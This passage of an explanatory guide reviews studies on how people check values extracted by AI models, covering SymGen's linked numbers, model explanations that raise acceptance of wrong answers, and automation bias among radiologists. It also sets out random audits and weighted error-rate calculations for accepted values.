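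Gosmar and Zenezini describe an invoice system that displays values and documents side by side. Reviewing a flagged document in this system takes about 45 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for entering an invoice by hand. The comparison does not include the number of errors reviewers miss.

A controlled experiment on SymGen, a system developed at MIT, measured both. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had GPT-4 write summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics. Where a summary needed a number, such as a player's points, the model wrote the name of the table cell that held it. A program then replaced the name with the number and linked the number to its cell, so a reader could hover over it to see the source.

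Sixty people each checked four summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers had put an error in some of the summaries by replacing a number with another from the table that differed by at most 2. With the links, people took about 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors.

SymGen copies each number exactly, but the model can still refer to the wrong cell. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* notes that a person checking the text may miss this error. The system also needs its source data in a table, so it may not save time on letters and contracts.

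Blanks also need review. A blank has no passage to highlight, so the reviewer needs to see the whole letter or every section that could contain the value. For "stopped drug", the screen could also highlight words such as "stopped" and "discontinued". It should offer separate choices for "the letter gives a value", "the letter does not say" and "unreadable", so that the reviewer has to decide about the blank instead of skipping it.

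### Why reviewers accept wrong values

Supporting text can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers extracted from three science news articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages chosen by a search program, and the third had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

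| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with an explanation accepted far more wrong answers. They did well overall because they accepted nearly every answer and most of the answers were right.

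Showing people retrieved passages saved time without increasing the share of wrong answers they accepted, which supports highlighting the source instead of adding a model's argument for the value. But for lists and summaries, accuracy was highest when people had the full article. The participants were members of the public, not professional reviewers, and the experiment included no fields whose answer was missing from the article.

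Evidence is mixed on whether citations help people judge a chatbot's answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that readers tended to rate incorrect claims about data as less accurate when citations linked the claims to the underlying analysis.

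One possible explanation is that citations help people who read them but mislead people who treat their presence as proof. None of these experiments tested the most relevant case for extraction, a real quotation from the document beside a value it doesn't support. But a main concern among clinicians and designers working on *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool for extracting data from ultrasound reports, was that highlighted evidence could falsely reassure users and encourage them to skim important fields.

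A suggested answer can sway experts even without supporting text. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have taught the readers to trust the system. A reviewer who has just confirmed a long run of correct values may come to trust an extraction model in the same way.

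For important fields, the screen can show the passage first and reveal the model's value only after the reviewer types an answer. For other fields, it can replace "Is this correct?" with a specific question, such as "Does this passage show that the patient takes amlodipine after this visit?"

### Auditing accepted answers

Reviewers who check only doubtful values never see the errors that received high scores. An organisation should therefore also audit a random sample of accepted values, including blanks, without showing the auditor the model's answers.

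In the example with 10,000 values, an audit of 800 of the 8,000 accepted values would find about nine errors if the auditor missed none. Nine errors would give a plausible range of 0.6% to 2.1% for the error rate among all the accepted values. A separate audit of the values that reviewers have already checked would show how many errors the reviewers miss.

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which covers insurance claims, recommends regular audits against samples extracted by experts and monitoring how often each field has a value. If the share of clinic letters from which a stopped drug was extracted fell from 30% to 10% after a change of model, the new model would probably be omitting drugs, even if every value it returned was correct.

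The audited values can also be used to recalibrate the scores and reset the thresholds. Each of the 800 audited values must count ten times, because it represents ten accepted values, while each reviewed value represents only itself. The nine errors from the audit then count as 90, which with the 210 from review gives 300 errors in 10,000 values, the correct rate of 3%. Pooling the values without weights would give 219 errors in 2,800, or 7.8%.
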